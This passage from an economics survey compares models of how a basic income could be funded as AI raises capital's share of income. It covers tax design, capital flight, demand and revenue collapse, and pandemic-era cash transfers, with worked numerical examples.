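| 11% | 5.6 | 190% of output | 3.2 | 83% of output |
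| 5% | 3.3 | 86% | 1.9 | 38% |
| 2.4% | 2.0 | 41% | 1.2 | 18% |

The first row is impossible because it requires capital to earn 190 per cent of output. Even if capital earned all income, capturing 5.8 cents on the dollar would fund a transfer of only 5.8 per cent of output. With running costs at 60 per cent, the government must capture at least 27.5 per cent of capital income (0.11 ÷ 0.40) before any improvement in AI could pay for the full transfer. AI that reached the threshold of 5.6 would therefore not make the payment affordable at today's capture rate. The threshold of 3.2 is possible, but only in an economy where workers earn less than a fifth of all income.

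Raising γ, which is meant to represent better AI, can also reduce output in the model. If σ is 0.5 and A is 1, output is 1 ÷ (γ²α²/K + (1 − α)²/L), where K is capital and L is labour. With half of tasks automated and one unit each of capital and labour, doubling γ reduces output from 2 to 0.8 and raises capital's share of income from 50 to 80 per cent. If better AI instead worked like having twice as many machines, output would rise to 2.67 and capital's share would fall to 33 per cent, because the scarce human tasks would become more valuable. Nayebi considered this more usual approach but rejected it because it makes AI's progress look less important when tasks are hard to replace. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how much of all income must go to capital than for showing how good AI must be.

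The 60 per cent deduction for running costs, which comes from estimates of OpenAI's costs, is probably too high for a whole economy. Much of what an AI company spends on computing is income for the owners of data centres, which the government can also tax. With no deduction, and with the government collecting the same share of capital income as it does today, capital income would have to be 76 per cent of output to fund the transfer, which is at least possible. But the American government already spends the corporate tax it collects, so a transfer funded from that revenue would require cuts elsewhere.

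Nayebi finds that the transfer would be easier to fund if a few companies dominated AI, because their profits would be larger, but consumers would pay higher prices. If an AI service costs $3 to provide and competition cuts its price from $10 to $4, a 33 per cent tax on profit raises 33 cents per sale instead of $2.31, but each customer saves $6. Nayebi does not recommend monopoly and suggests that governments that open AI markets to competition also find other ways to share the gains.

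### Why the American threshold does not fit the world

Eleven per cent of world output would pay each person about $140 a month, compared with the $1,000 that each American adult would get. The last row of the table shows a payment of $30 a month, which costs 2.4 per cent of world output, but the thresholds in that row still assume American conditions.

Those conditions are unusual. The threshold is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that machines can do, so it is twice as high in a country where that share is 21 per cent instead of 42. Many poor countries also have less capital and weaker tax offices. A government that captures 5 per cent of capital income could fund a transfer of at most 2 per cent of output after running costs, however productive AI became.

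Most importantly, the country that needs the revenue may not be the one where the income arises, as with the Manila call centre. Nayebi points out that a country hosting AI laboratories or data centres can tax their profits more easily than one importing their services. Companies can also record their profits elsewhere by charging their subsidiaries for patents or cloud computing. A worldwide calculation must therefore use the share of capital income that reaches a common fund, which is lower than the share governments collect. If governments captured 33 per cent and passed on a tenth of that, the fund would receive 3.3 per cent. After running costs of 60 per cent, it could pay each person about $17 a month from today's world output, even if all of that output went to capital.

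Workers, users, mines and public research in many other countries contribute to the value of AI, and Nayebi does not argue that the countries hosting AI companies deserve all the revenue. The paper mentions royalties, internationally governed funds and taxes on payments that leave a country as ways to share this revenue, but does not choose between them or estimate how much they would raise.

### Which income to tax

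Nayebi treats AI and the machines it runs on as one kind of capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, separate the two, and this changes which taxes work. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including computer chips and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI software. Neither is much use without the other, so whichever is scarcer earns most of the income.

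When a taxi company has too few drivers, they can demand a large part of each fare. But if software can drive any car and costs almost nothing to copy, the fares go mainly to whoever owns the cars.

The effect can be large. Suppose output is 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/S), where K is physical capital and S is the supply of instructions. With one unit of each, output is 1 and each earns half of it. If AI raises S to 9 while K stays the same, output rises to 1.8, but capital now earns 90 per cent of it. The income from instructions falls from 0.5 to 0.18, even though their supply is nine times as large.

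The effect on wages depends on whether production still needs people. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, people move to the remaining ones, where their work is scarce and well paid. After a period of higher inequality, wages settle at a stable share of income. With transformative AI, which Growiec and colleagues define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Physical capital's share approaches 100 per cent, and inequality comes to depend on who owns that capital. A permanent basic income large enough to replace wages is therefore necessary only with transformative AI, although people may need help during the transition in both cases.

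Whether an equal payment narrows the gap between incomes depends on the tax that funds it. In this example, a worker earns $20,000 a year and spends all of it. An owner earns $20,000 in wages and $80,000 from capital, and spends $50,000. Each receives $4,000, so the tax must raise $8,000.

| How the $8,000 is raised | Worker's income | Owner's income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment and no tax | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
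| Payment without any tax | $24,000 | $104,000 | $80,000 |
| 20% tax on wages | $20,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 11.4% tax on spending | $21,714 | $98,286 | $76,571 |
| 10% tax on capital income | $24,000 | $96,000 | $72,000 |

(Tax on spending is subtracted from income, and spending does not change.)

Under the wage tax, both people get back exactly what they paid. The spending tax helps the worker less than the capital tax does because the owner saves half their income. But a constant spending tax does not discourage saving, and Growiec and colleagues report research that favours such taxes while wages are a shrinking share of income. If AI systems eventually use much of the world's output for purposes other than human consumption, a spending tax will not cover that output.

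The payment also has to grow. Suppose output per head is $15,200, capital's share is 48 per cent, and the payment starts at 10 per cent of capital income, or $730 a year. If output per head then grows by 5 per cent a year after inflation for 30 years and capital's share rises to 80 per cent, a payment that rises only with prices will still be worth $730. One indexed to output will be worth about $3,150, and one indexed to capital income about $5,260. Growiec and colleagues favour indexing to capital income in a world with transformative AI, but expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases.

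#### Why token taxes fade

A tax on AI software may reduce inequality quickly, since fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. In the model, however, software's share of income tends to zero in the long run because software is abundant and hardware is scarce. A 20 per cent tax on software income raises 2 per cent of output if software earns 10 per cent of output, but only 0.2 per cent if its share falls to 1 per cent. A tax on capital continues to raise revenue because capital's share stays stable or grows.

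Growiec and colleagues treat a token tax as a tax on software income alone, but actual token taxes could work differently. The price of a token also covers chips, buildings and electricity, so a percentage tax on AI companies' revenue would reach some of the income from hardware. A fixed charge per token would keep raising money if use grew, even if the price of tokens collapsed. The model is a good argument against relying on software companies' profits, but a weaker one against taxes on AI use in general.

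The income from software might also last longer than the model implies. If one company had a much better system than its competitors and kept it secret, it could charge a high price even though copies cost almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues leave market power unspecified and assume that payments roughly follow what each input adds to production.

Governments could tax hardware before companies build it. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal, *AI 2040*, for countries to cap the number of robots and the amount of computing power, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. This would work much like a capital tax but be harder to avoid, if inspectors could monitor construction. Land is also hard to hide, but according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite, natural resources, including land, earn less than 5 per cent of income. If that share holds worldwide,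 taxing away all of those earnings would provide at most $63 a month per person.

#### Countries that do not own the capital

Foreign ownership of capital can make a country both more equal and poorer. Suppose output is 100, capital earns 60, and foreigners own two-thirds of the capital. Then 40 leaves the country, and residents keep 60 instead of 100. The gap between rich and poor residents is smaller than if the local rich owned all the capital, but the poor are no better off. Growiec and colleagues expect this in economies behind the technological frontier, and their model gives the same result if autonomous AI systems come to control the capital.

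A government can tax a foreign-owned robot in a local factory more easily than an AI service run from a data centre abroad. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, favour broad taxes based on where the customer is, as more effective and less distorting than some narrower taxes on foreign companies' revenue. A company can move its headquarters more easily than it can move its customers. But these taxes raise little money where customers are poor. If output per head is $1,000 a year and people spend 5 per cent of it on imported AI services, a 15 per cent tax raises $7.50 per person a year.

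Growiec and colleagues make no numerical predictions, and their model does not include how saving and investment respond to taxes. In their equations, a 100 per cent tax on capital income equalises incomes, but hardly anyone would invest in a new data centre under such a tax. Judging how high the tax could go requires a model in which investors respond to it.

### What happens when capital can move

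*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) uses such a model. It covers 99 per cent of the world's population in 17 regions and simulates people of every age from 0 to 100 as they work, save and retire. In each region, the top 4 per cent of earners are high-skilled, the next 20 per cent are middle-skilled and the remaining 76 per cent are low-skilled. Companies choose between existing technology and a newer kind that uses more capital and less labour.

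In the main scenario, labour's share of American income falls ten times faster over thirty years than it otherwise would. Capital's share rises from 34 per cent to 60 per cent by 2060. The new technology requires heavy investment, but people save less because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates therefore rise around the world.

Higher interest rates discourage automation most where wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and loses 7 per cent of its value each year. Interest and depreciation together cost its owner $10,000 a year at 3 per cent interest and $15,000 at 8 per cent. An employer who would otherwise pay a worker $50,000 a year buys the robot at either rate, but one who would pay $12,000 buys it only at the lower rate.

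In the model, regions with low wages adopt the technology late and lose investment to those that adopt it early. Growth slows in China, India and Africa, and China does not adopt the technology until 2046. In more extreme scenarios, with a capital share of 90 per cent or more, so much capital leaves Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa that for a time they cannot afford the welfare payments they had already planned. This loss of investment is a stronger argument for a global payment than lost call-centre jobs alone, because it means AI could make a country poorer without replacing any of its workers.

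The date for China looks wrong, since China and the United States already account for most of the net demand for imported AI equipment. The model also includes no special benefit for countries that supply that equipment, such as South Korea and Taiwan. The effect on interest rates is more plausible than the list of winners and losers.

Benzell and Ye's summary and the body of their paper differ on how much AI raises output. In the summary, AI raises American output by 71 per cent by 2050 and leaves world output "virtually unchanged". In the body, the American gain is 75 per cent and the effect on world output is "massively positive". Timing explains part of the difference, because the world gains mainly after the middle of the century. A global fund that relied on AI to increase world output might therefore wait decades for that increase, even while American output rose sharply.

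#### A payment of $5,000 a year in the United States

Benzell and Ye add a permanent basic income of $5,000 a year, in 2022 dollars, to existing American benefits. They describe the recipients as all adults in one place and as all Americans in another. Paying it to all Americans would cost about 5.6 per cent of output, based on today's output of roughly $90,000 per person.

| Tax that funds the payment | Low-skilled 76% | Middle- and high-skilled | Output in 2050 |
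|---|---|---|---|
| More of all existing personal taxes | Gain | Lose | 2–3% lower |
| Higher income tax on top earners | Gain most | Lose | 2–3% lower |
| Flat tax on consumption | Gain | Lose | 2–3% lower |
| Corporate tax in one country alone | Lose | Lose | Lower, no figure given |

The loss of 2 to 3 per cent is small compared with the gain from AI. If AI raised output by 75 per cent, the payment would reduce the gain to about 70 to 72 per cent. Low-skilled Americans do best under the income tax because they would have to pay part of the other two taxes themselves.

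The case for redistribution depends on whom AI replaces. In the main scenario, low-skilled workers earn only $10,000 more a year by 2060 and high-skilled workers earn $350,000 more, but both groups are better off than without AI. If AI mainly replaces lower-paid work, the low-skilled group's share of national income falls from 22 per cent to 4 per cent, and everyone in it born before 2060 is worse off. Wages in the model adjust until the labour market balances, so it describes falling pay better than lasting unemployment. A basic income may be worth more to people who lose all their wages than these results suggest.

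The corporate tax fails because companies leave. Suppose corporate profits are 10 per cent of output and the payment costs 5.6 per cent of output. The tax rate would have to rise by 56 percentage points if every company stayed. If a fifth of profits moved abroad, it would have to rise by 70 points, and the higher rate would drive out more companies.

#### How strongly companies react to taxes

Evidence from actual tax changes suggests that investment responds gradually. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a chapter on how one country's corporate tax affects others. According to Anadolu's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*, the IMF found that raising a country's corporate tax rate by one percentage point relative to other countries reduces foreign direct investment by about 0.5 per cent of output in total over three years.

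In a country with output of $1 trillion, the extra percentage point of tax on profits reduces investment by $5 billion. If profits are 10 per cent of output, it raises about $1 billion a year. If the lost investment would have earned 10 per cent a year and paid a quarter of that in tax, the government loses $125 million a year, far less than it gains. The country also loses some output and wages.

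This agrees with a study of tax returns from 16 countries by Claudio Agostini and co-authors. EconoTimes' *Corporate Tax Study Finds Small Rate Hikes Raise Revenue in 16 Countries* reports that small rate increases would raise revenue in all of them, even after companies adjusted the income they report. This result cannot be extrapolated to a rise of 50 points, because a wider gap between countries makes moving worthwhile for companies that would ignore a small difference. A modest corporate tax can contribute to a basic income even if one country acts alone, but that does not refute Benzell and Ye's warning about funding the whole payment this way.

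Companies also respond by moving profits on paper, which they can do wherever their factories are. The IMF finds that stronger rules against tax avoidance protect revenue while supporting output. Benzell and Ye, like Growiec and colleagues, think international coordination would make taxes on capital work better.

However, not all countries would gain from coordination. *Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* (Dyrda, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a global minimum tax that lets low-tax countries collect more from the subsidiaries of American companies. The tax lowers output and tax revenue in the United States. The United States, which has the most AI income to share, may therefore have a financial reason to resist an agreement on sharing it.

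Letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment when they buy it can limit the tax's damage to investment. Suppose a company spends $100 on equipment that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. If the company can deduct the cost only in the second year, a 30 per cent tax takes $3 of its $10 profit and cuts its return from 10 to 7 per cent. If it can deduct the full cost at once, it saves $30 in tax immediately, so the equipment costs it $70. A year later it keeps $77 of the $110 after tax, which is still a 10 per cent return on the $70.

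Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, reports the IMF's estimate that typical corporate taxes raise the cost of capital by 15 to 20 per cent. Letting companies deduct investment immediately, while still taxing exceptional profits, would raise long-run output by 2.1 to 2.7 per cent. Benzell and Ye's basic income would reduce output by about the same amount. However, the government in effect pays 30 per cent of the investment before it receives 30 per cent of the proceeds, so AI companies might owe little or no tax for years during a construction boom.

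### Universal basic capital and long-run costs

Growiec and colleagues think universal basic capital would reduce inequality more reliably than a basic income. If everyone owns a share of the world's capital, their income automatically grows with it, and no parliament has to raise the payment each year. Owners would also have less opportunity to hide income or move it abroad. But people must not be able to trade their shares, because those who need money quickly would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

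Benzell and Ye simulate a policy with the same name. The government gives $500 a year until 2030 to low- and middle-skilled Americans aged 21 to 35. It also taxes their consumption to encourage saving and refunds the tax as a lump sum, aiming to add about $50,000 of savings per young adult. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain modestly, but output is 0.5 per cent lower by 2050 and 5 per cent lower by 2100.

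Growiec and colleagues model a policy that redistributes the ownership of capital, while Benzell and Ye model one that makes young workers give up consumption to buy it. In Benzell and Ye's model, the extra American savings largely flow into a world capital market too big for them to affect much, and participants later work less because they have income from capital. Benzell and Ye also blame the taxes that fund the subsidy. Neither the reduced work nor the taxes explain the 5 per cent loss in 2100 well, because the subsidy ends in 2030 and its youngest recipients would be 91 in 2100. Benzell and Ye's result is evidence against this savings scheme but not against giving everyone shares in a public fund.

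A permanent basic income could reduce saving and training in the long run. A household that keeps $5,000 in case its wages stop may save less once it can count on a payment. Taxes on wages also reduce the reward for training. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a worker's pay by $3,000 a year. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the course takes 9.5 years to pay for itself. If the rate rises to 45 per cent to fund a basic income, it takes 12.1 years. If fewer people train, earnings fall and the rate has to rise again. These effects may take a generation to appear, so short trials could miss them.

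Poor families might instead use the payment to keep a child in school or take a course they could not otherwise afford. Funding the payment with a tax on capital income would not directly lower the reward for training, although the tax could reduce future wages by reducing investment. If AI eventually does skilled work more cheaply than people, discouraging people from acquiring skills will cost the economy much less than it would today.

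### Where the models agree and clash

In all three models, the income from automation goes mainly to owners of capital unless governments act, and the kind of tax or ownership they choose can decide whether poorer people gain. AI progress alone is not enough to fund a basic income in any of them. Nayebi's scenario can be checked against Benzell and Ye's, in which capital receives 60 per cent of American output in 2060. With Nayebi's running costs and current public capture, this would fund a transfer of 3.5 per cent of output. Capture of 33 per cent would fund 7.9 per cent. The full 11 per cent, enough to pay American adults $12,000 a year at today's level of output, would require capture of about 46 per cent. Even an economy transformed by AI would need much higher taxes or public ownership to fund that payment, although a given share of output would buy more as the economy grew.

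The models differ on who gains while people still do some of the essential work. Growiec and colleagues expect the scarcity of human work to support wages. Nayebi also assumes that human tasks remain essential, but capital's share of income still rises in that model because of the unusual way AI enters the equations. Growiec and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point, because making machines more productive should not by itself reduce output.

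Scarce hardware is a less certain source of lasting revenue. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, argues that it depends on whether demand keeps computing capacity full. If people want only a million pages translated each day and chips become ten times as efficient, nine-tenths of the chips become unnecessary and chip owners can charge very little. If people keep finding new uses for every chip, owners can keep charging high prices. In Song's simulations, which use invented values, income from computing falls almost to zero in the first case and rises by about a third in the second. A fund that relies on one kind of hardware would therefore be riskier than one that owns or taxes many kinds of capital.

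Lower saving can make a payment easier to fund as a share of output but still leave people with less to spend. In Nayebi's model, a 10 per cent fall in the saving rate lowers the threshold by about 3.5 per cent, because scarcer capital earns a larger share of income. But a fund would then receive a larger share of a smaller economy. In Benzell and Ye's model, lower saving raises interest rates and holds back poor countries.

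All three models also assume that someone buys whatever the economy produces. A different kind of model drops this assumption and shows what happens if companies replace so many workers that they lose their own customers.

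## What happens to the payment in an economic collapse

A basic income can limit a collapse in demand if the money comes from people who would otherwise have saved it. It cannot prevent a collapse in tax revenue, because it depends on that revenue. If output collapses, a basic income can only change who bears the loss.

### A collapse of demand

Companies that replace workers with AI also lose some of their customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that companies that foresee this still automate because each one keeps everything it saves by automating a job but loses only a small part of the sales that the layoff costs the whole market.

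In their model, N identical firms sell in one market, and each can replace any of its workers with AI. In their example, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, laid-off workers get back 30 per cent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income in the market. With a wage of $100 and seven firms, one layoff has these effects:

1. The firm saves $70, because AI does the work for $30.
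2. The worker loses $100, gets $30 back and is $70 poorer.
3. The worker spends $35 less in the market.
4. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated loses $5 in sales and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

The firm therefore gains $65 from a layoff that adds only $35 to the seven firms' combined profit, before the cost of fitting AI into the work. That cost rises with each job automated. Suppose the next job costs $10 to automate once a firm has automated 10 per cent of its jobs, $50 at 50 per cent, and so on. Each firm then stops at 65 per cent, although their combined profit would be highest if all seven stopped at 35 per cent. In a market with very many firms, each loses almost nothing from its own layoffs and automates 70 per cent of its jobs. This is twice the efficient rate, meaning the rate that is best for the firms' combined profits, without any weight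 on workers' welfare.

| Per original job, at a wage of $100 | No automation | Best for all firms together | Seven competing firms | Very many firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| Change in profit | 0 | +$6.10 | +$1.60 | 0 |
| Workers' income, including what they get back | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 | $51 |

With very many firms, workers lose almost half their income and owners gain nothing. Each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, where *s* is the saving per job, *ℓ* is the market's lost sales per job, *N* is the number of firms and *k* is how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. The best share for all firms together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

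Firms that foresee the loss of sales still have a reason to automate. A firm that automates less loses sales anyway when its rivals lay people off, and it gives up some of the savings from automation. If four of the seven firms agreed to act together, they would automate 50 per cent of their jobs while the other three stayed at 65 per cent, but each of the four could gain by breaking the agreement.

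#### Basic income and a tax on automation

Suppose a basic income raises spending in this market by $10 per original job. Every firm's sales rise, whether or not it automates. A firm considering its next layoff still expects to gain $65 before the cost of integrating AI, so it still automates 65 per cent of its jobs. The payment gives people more to live on and supports sales, but it doesn't slow the layoffs. Funding it with a tax on profits doesn't change this, because a 30 per cent tax takes the same share of profit at every level of automation.

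Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that the extra sales could attract new firms, leaving each firm with a smaller share of the lost demand. In their example, going from seven firms to twenty raises automation only from 65 to 68 per cent.

Money that goes only to people who lose their jobs does more to reduce the harm from each layoff. If they got back 60 per cent of their lost income instead of 30, the market would lose $20 in sales per layoff instead of $35, and the efficient rate would rise from 35 to 50 per cent. But generous support of this kind may weaken people's incentive to retrain or take another job.

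A tax on each automated job can remove all the excess automation. With seven firms, the right tax is $30, the loss that each layoff imposes on the other six. The tax reduces a firm's gain from $65 to $35, so the firm stops after automating 35 per cent of its jobs. At that level of automation, the tax raises $10.50 per original job, which could fund part of a basic income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard the tax and a basic income as complementary, but they see more lasting value in using the revenue for retraining, because people who find good new jobs keep spending.

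This tax would be much harder to collect than a tax on profits. A government would have to decide what counts as an automated job at a new company that never employed anyone to do the work. Companies could also automate abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or a charge at the border. Neither would easily help when the American insurer replaces its Manila call centre under a contract that the Philippines cannot tax. The lost spending hurts shops in Manila, and the insurer has no reason to consider that harm.

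#### How much depends on owners' spending

The basic version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If they spent half, the $70 saving from each layoff would bring back $35 of spending, the same amount the worker no longer spends. In an extension of the model that includes this spending, the seven firms still automate 61 per cent of their jobs instead of 35. This excess remains because nobody in the model receives the money that firms pay to fit AI into their work. In practice, engineers and consultants would earn it, and if they also spent half of it in the market, the excess would disappear.

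The model also keeps output constant and lets prices fall until everything sells. Lost demand therefore lowers prices and profits but doesn't leave goods unsold or cause further job losses, and people who keep their wages can buy more. The model is therefore good evidence that competition can push automation too far, but not that an economy would collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the problem may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

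In February 2026, Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an imaginary memo from June 2028. In this scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, share prices have fallen by 38 per cent, and well-paid workers who have lost their jobs are defaulting on their mortgages, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. A basic income would do little about the mortgages. If a household lost a $10,000 monthly salary, a basic income of $1,000 a month would cover only a third of a $3,000 mortgage payment. Shah has called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, as Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports.

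The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the scenario works only if wages collapse and owners spend none of their income, but that owners in fact spend, reinvest or pay tax on their profits. It also expects wide use of AI to raise the price of computing until some people are cheaper to employ than AI. American unemployment is still far below the 10.2 per cent in the memo, though the memo's scenario is set a year and a half from now.

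#### When owners save more than companies invest

Citadel's point about reinvestment is correct only if companies want to invest as much as owners want to save. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy where companies may want to invest less than that. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners, who are the richest tenth of people, save a larger share of their income as they become richer.

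Suppose output is 100. Workers earn and spend 60, and owners receive 40 and spend it all on consumption and new equipment. Automation then raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 per cent, while the central bank keeps inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged. In the model, owners still want to consume and invest only 40. Output therefore falls to 93, where the owners' 43 per cent share equals 40. Workers now earn 53, 12 per cent less than before, in an economy that could eventually produce 110 with everyone employed.

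A basic income could stop this fall. If the government taxed owners 3.33 and divided the money equally among everyone, workers would receive nine-tenths of it, or 3. Output could then stay at 100. Workers would have 60, made up of 57 in earnings and the 3 they received, and owners would have 40 after the tax and their own payment. Preventing the slump would cost about 3 per cent of output, provided the tax did not lead owners to spend less. Producing the full 110 would require a net transfer of about 7.3, or less if higher sales encouraged companies to invest more.

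The central bank could instead cut interest rates, which encourages owners to spend and companies to invest. In the model this can turn the slump into a boom that eventually leaves workers about 4.5 per cent better off than before automation. But rates cannot fall far below zero, and Fornaro and Wolf find that automation may raise prices at first. Companies want fewer workers, so full employment requires wages to fall relative to prices. Since employers rarely cut pay, this requires prices to rise.

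Extra spending from a basic income therefore helps most when interest rates have reached zero and workers are idle, but early in the transition it could add to inflation. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which raise workers' incomes and make workers cheaper to hire. Those policies would not help people whom no company wants to employ even at the lower cost.

Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, and note that AI could raise demand if people expect it to bring faster growth. Their model has no foreign trade, so it fits the world as a whole better than it fits any single country. When one government pays its citizens more, they spend part of the money on imports, whereas a global payment would keep all the extra demand within the countries that fund it. However, there is no world central bank to set interest rates alongside the payment.

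### A collapse of tax revenue

Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. Across members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), personal income taxes bring in about a quarter of tax revenue and social security contributions another quarter. Some income tax falls on dividends and rent, so somewhat less than half of tax revenue comes from labour income.

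If labour's share of income shrinks, governments can raise the tax rate on wages, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that such a tax could raise:

*highest revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)*

Here ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. The table uses 0.5, so a 10 per cent fall in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 per cent.

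| Labour share of output | Revenue from a 30% tax on wages | Highest possible revenue | Tax rate that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 15.6% of output | 41% of output | 79% |
| 39% | 11.7% | 33% | 84% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 18% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 5% | 98% |

The last two columns show a theoretical limit that no government would want to reach. If the labour share fell to 20 per cent, an ordinary 30 per cent tax on labour income would raise 6 per cent of output. A global payment of $100 a month costs 7.9 per cent, so the tax would not cover it and would leave nothing for schools or hospitals.

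ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, considers such a collapse highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations. It advises governments not to redesign their taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline. Growth also gives tax revenue some protection. If the labour share fell from 52 to 39 per cent of output while output rose by a third, a 30 per cent tax on wages would raise as much money as before. Output would take about ten years to rise that much at 3 per cent annual growth. The revenue could still fund a payment with the same purchasing power, but not one that rises with output, since that payment would cost a third more.

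The danger is greatest if the labour share falls quickly, as in AI companies' predictions of job loss within a few years. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a wage tax combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a worker who earns $100 and pays a 20 per cent wage tax can buy $80 of goods. With a 25 per cent sales tax instead, the worker can still buy $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax. But someone living on existing wealth also pays the sales tax, and would have paid nothing under the wage tax.

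A single consumption tax replacing all American taxes would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent, because those taxes equal about a quarter of output and consumption equals about two-thirds. Funding the $100 monthly payment would add 12 percentage points if consumption is also two-thirds of world output. The rate does not depend on whether people get their income from work or from machines.

The revenue from a consumption tax depends on how much people spend. Owners who save most of their gains postpone the tax, perhaps for decades, and in the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, workers' spending falls by 12 per cent. The tax would therefore raise less when demand collapsed, just when people needed the payment most. The payment would support some of that spending, but a government would still have to borrow or use savings to keep paying it.

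In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns its revenue to everyone in equal payments, which are in effect a basic income. If wages disappeared, a very high consumption tax would make everyone's consumption almost equal without discouraging saving. They concede that evasion and untaxed production at home would prevent such rates in practice, and that governments might then also have to tax the ordinary return on capital.

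In their most distant scenario, autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and use its output for their own growth, so people consume very little of it. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital is then about 4 per cent, equal to the rate at which people discount the future. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to grow. If such systems held capital worth three times today's world output, the tax would raise about $15 trillion a year, or $152 a month for each person.

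All these taxes take time to set up. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments improve the collection of consumption taxes and buy shares in AI companies through public funds before wages start to disappear. A global basic income that relied on wage taxes at first would have to switch to other funding while its revenue was falling.

### A collapse of output

If war, disaster or disease cuts world output by 30 per cent, to $88 trillion, a payment of $100 a month still costs about $10 trillion a year. The cost rises from 7.9 to 11.3 per cent of output. In general, the new share is the old one divided by (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fall in output as a fraction.

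A scheme could respond in several ways.

| Rule for the payment | Monthly payment after a 30% fall | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed purchasing power, funded by taxes | $100 | 11.3% |
| Fixed share of output | $70 | 7.9% |
| Share of average output over the past five years | $94 in the first year, $70 by the fifth | 10.6%, falling to 7.9% |
| Fixed purchasing power, partly from a reserve | $100 | 7.9% from taxes, 3.4% from the reserve |

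The fixed payment protects the poor best. Suppose everyone's own income falls by 30 per cent in the earlier example with five income groups. If the payment is linked to output, everyone's total income also falls by 30 per cent. With a fixed payment, the poorest fifth's total income falls by only 12 per cent, from $1,937 to $1,697 a year, while the richest fifth's falls by 32 per cent. The extra loss for the rich is small, but collecting the money requires a higher tax rate when many businesses are failing and governments also need money for repairs or defence.

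Inflation could make a payment fixed in dollars lose as much buying power as one linked to output. If people spend as much money as before on 30 per cent fewer goods, prices rise by about 43 per cent, and $100 buys what $70 used to buy. In that case, only a payment that rises with prices protects the poor.

Growiec and colleagues propose linking the payment to capital income, a rule designed for an economy in which that income grows. The rule would work poorly in this kind of collapse because profits usually fall faster than output. If capital income halved while output fell by 30 per cent, the payment would drop to $50 a month.

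A reserve avoids an immediate tax increase but has to be large. Covering the missing $30 a month for everyone would cost about $3 trillion a year, or $9 trillion for three years. Saving that much would take 14 years at 0.5 per cent of today's world output a year, ignoring any investment return. If the reserve held company shares and their value halved in the collapse, it would last only a year and a half.

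A country hit by a disaster can sell its foreign assets and import food from places that still produce it, but a global reserve cannot help in this way because the world as a whole cannot import anything. When a global fund sells shares, the buyers give up money they could have spent themselves, so the sale only changes who can buy the remaining goods. Unlike a larger financial reserve, stocks of grain, fuel and medicine would add to what people can consume.

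### What governments did in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested emergency cash payments to very large numbers of people. In July 2020 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) proposed a temporary basic income for 2.7 billion people who were poor or at risk of poverty in 132 developing countries. Despite its name, the proposal would have excluded people on higher incomes, and its cheapest version would have varied the payment according to income.

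Topping up people's incomes to a set level would have cost $199 billion a month at PPP, while giving each of them the same $5.50 a day would have cost $465 billion. Six months of payments would have taken between 1.6 and 3.8 per cent of the countries' yearly output. The UNDP suggested that governments could fund them by suspending repayments on their foreign debts. Making the equal payment permanent would have cost about 7.6 per cent of output every year, more than a pause in debt repayments could cover for long.

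Governments created or expanded many schemes of their own, but no worldwide scheme followed. A 2022 World Bank review by Ugo Gentilini found that pandemic cash transfers reached about 1.36 billion people, or one in six people worldwide. This was the largest expansion of cash payments on record, but most people received nothing from it, including many who did not need help.

How quickly payments arrived depended largely on whether a government already knew whom to pay and how. Togo launched a programme called Novissi in April 2020. Informal workers registered by mobile phone with their voter identity numbers, and those who qualified could receive money on their phones almost at once. India sent money to about 200 million women who already had basic bank accounts. The United States began depositing $1,200 per adult within about three weeks of authorising the payments, but people who had not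 filed tax returns often had to register first.

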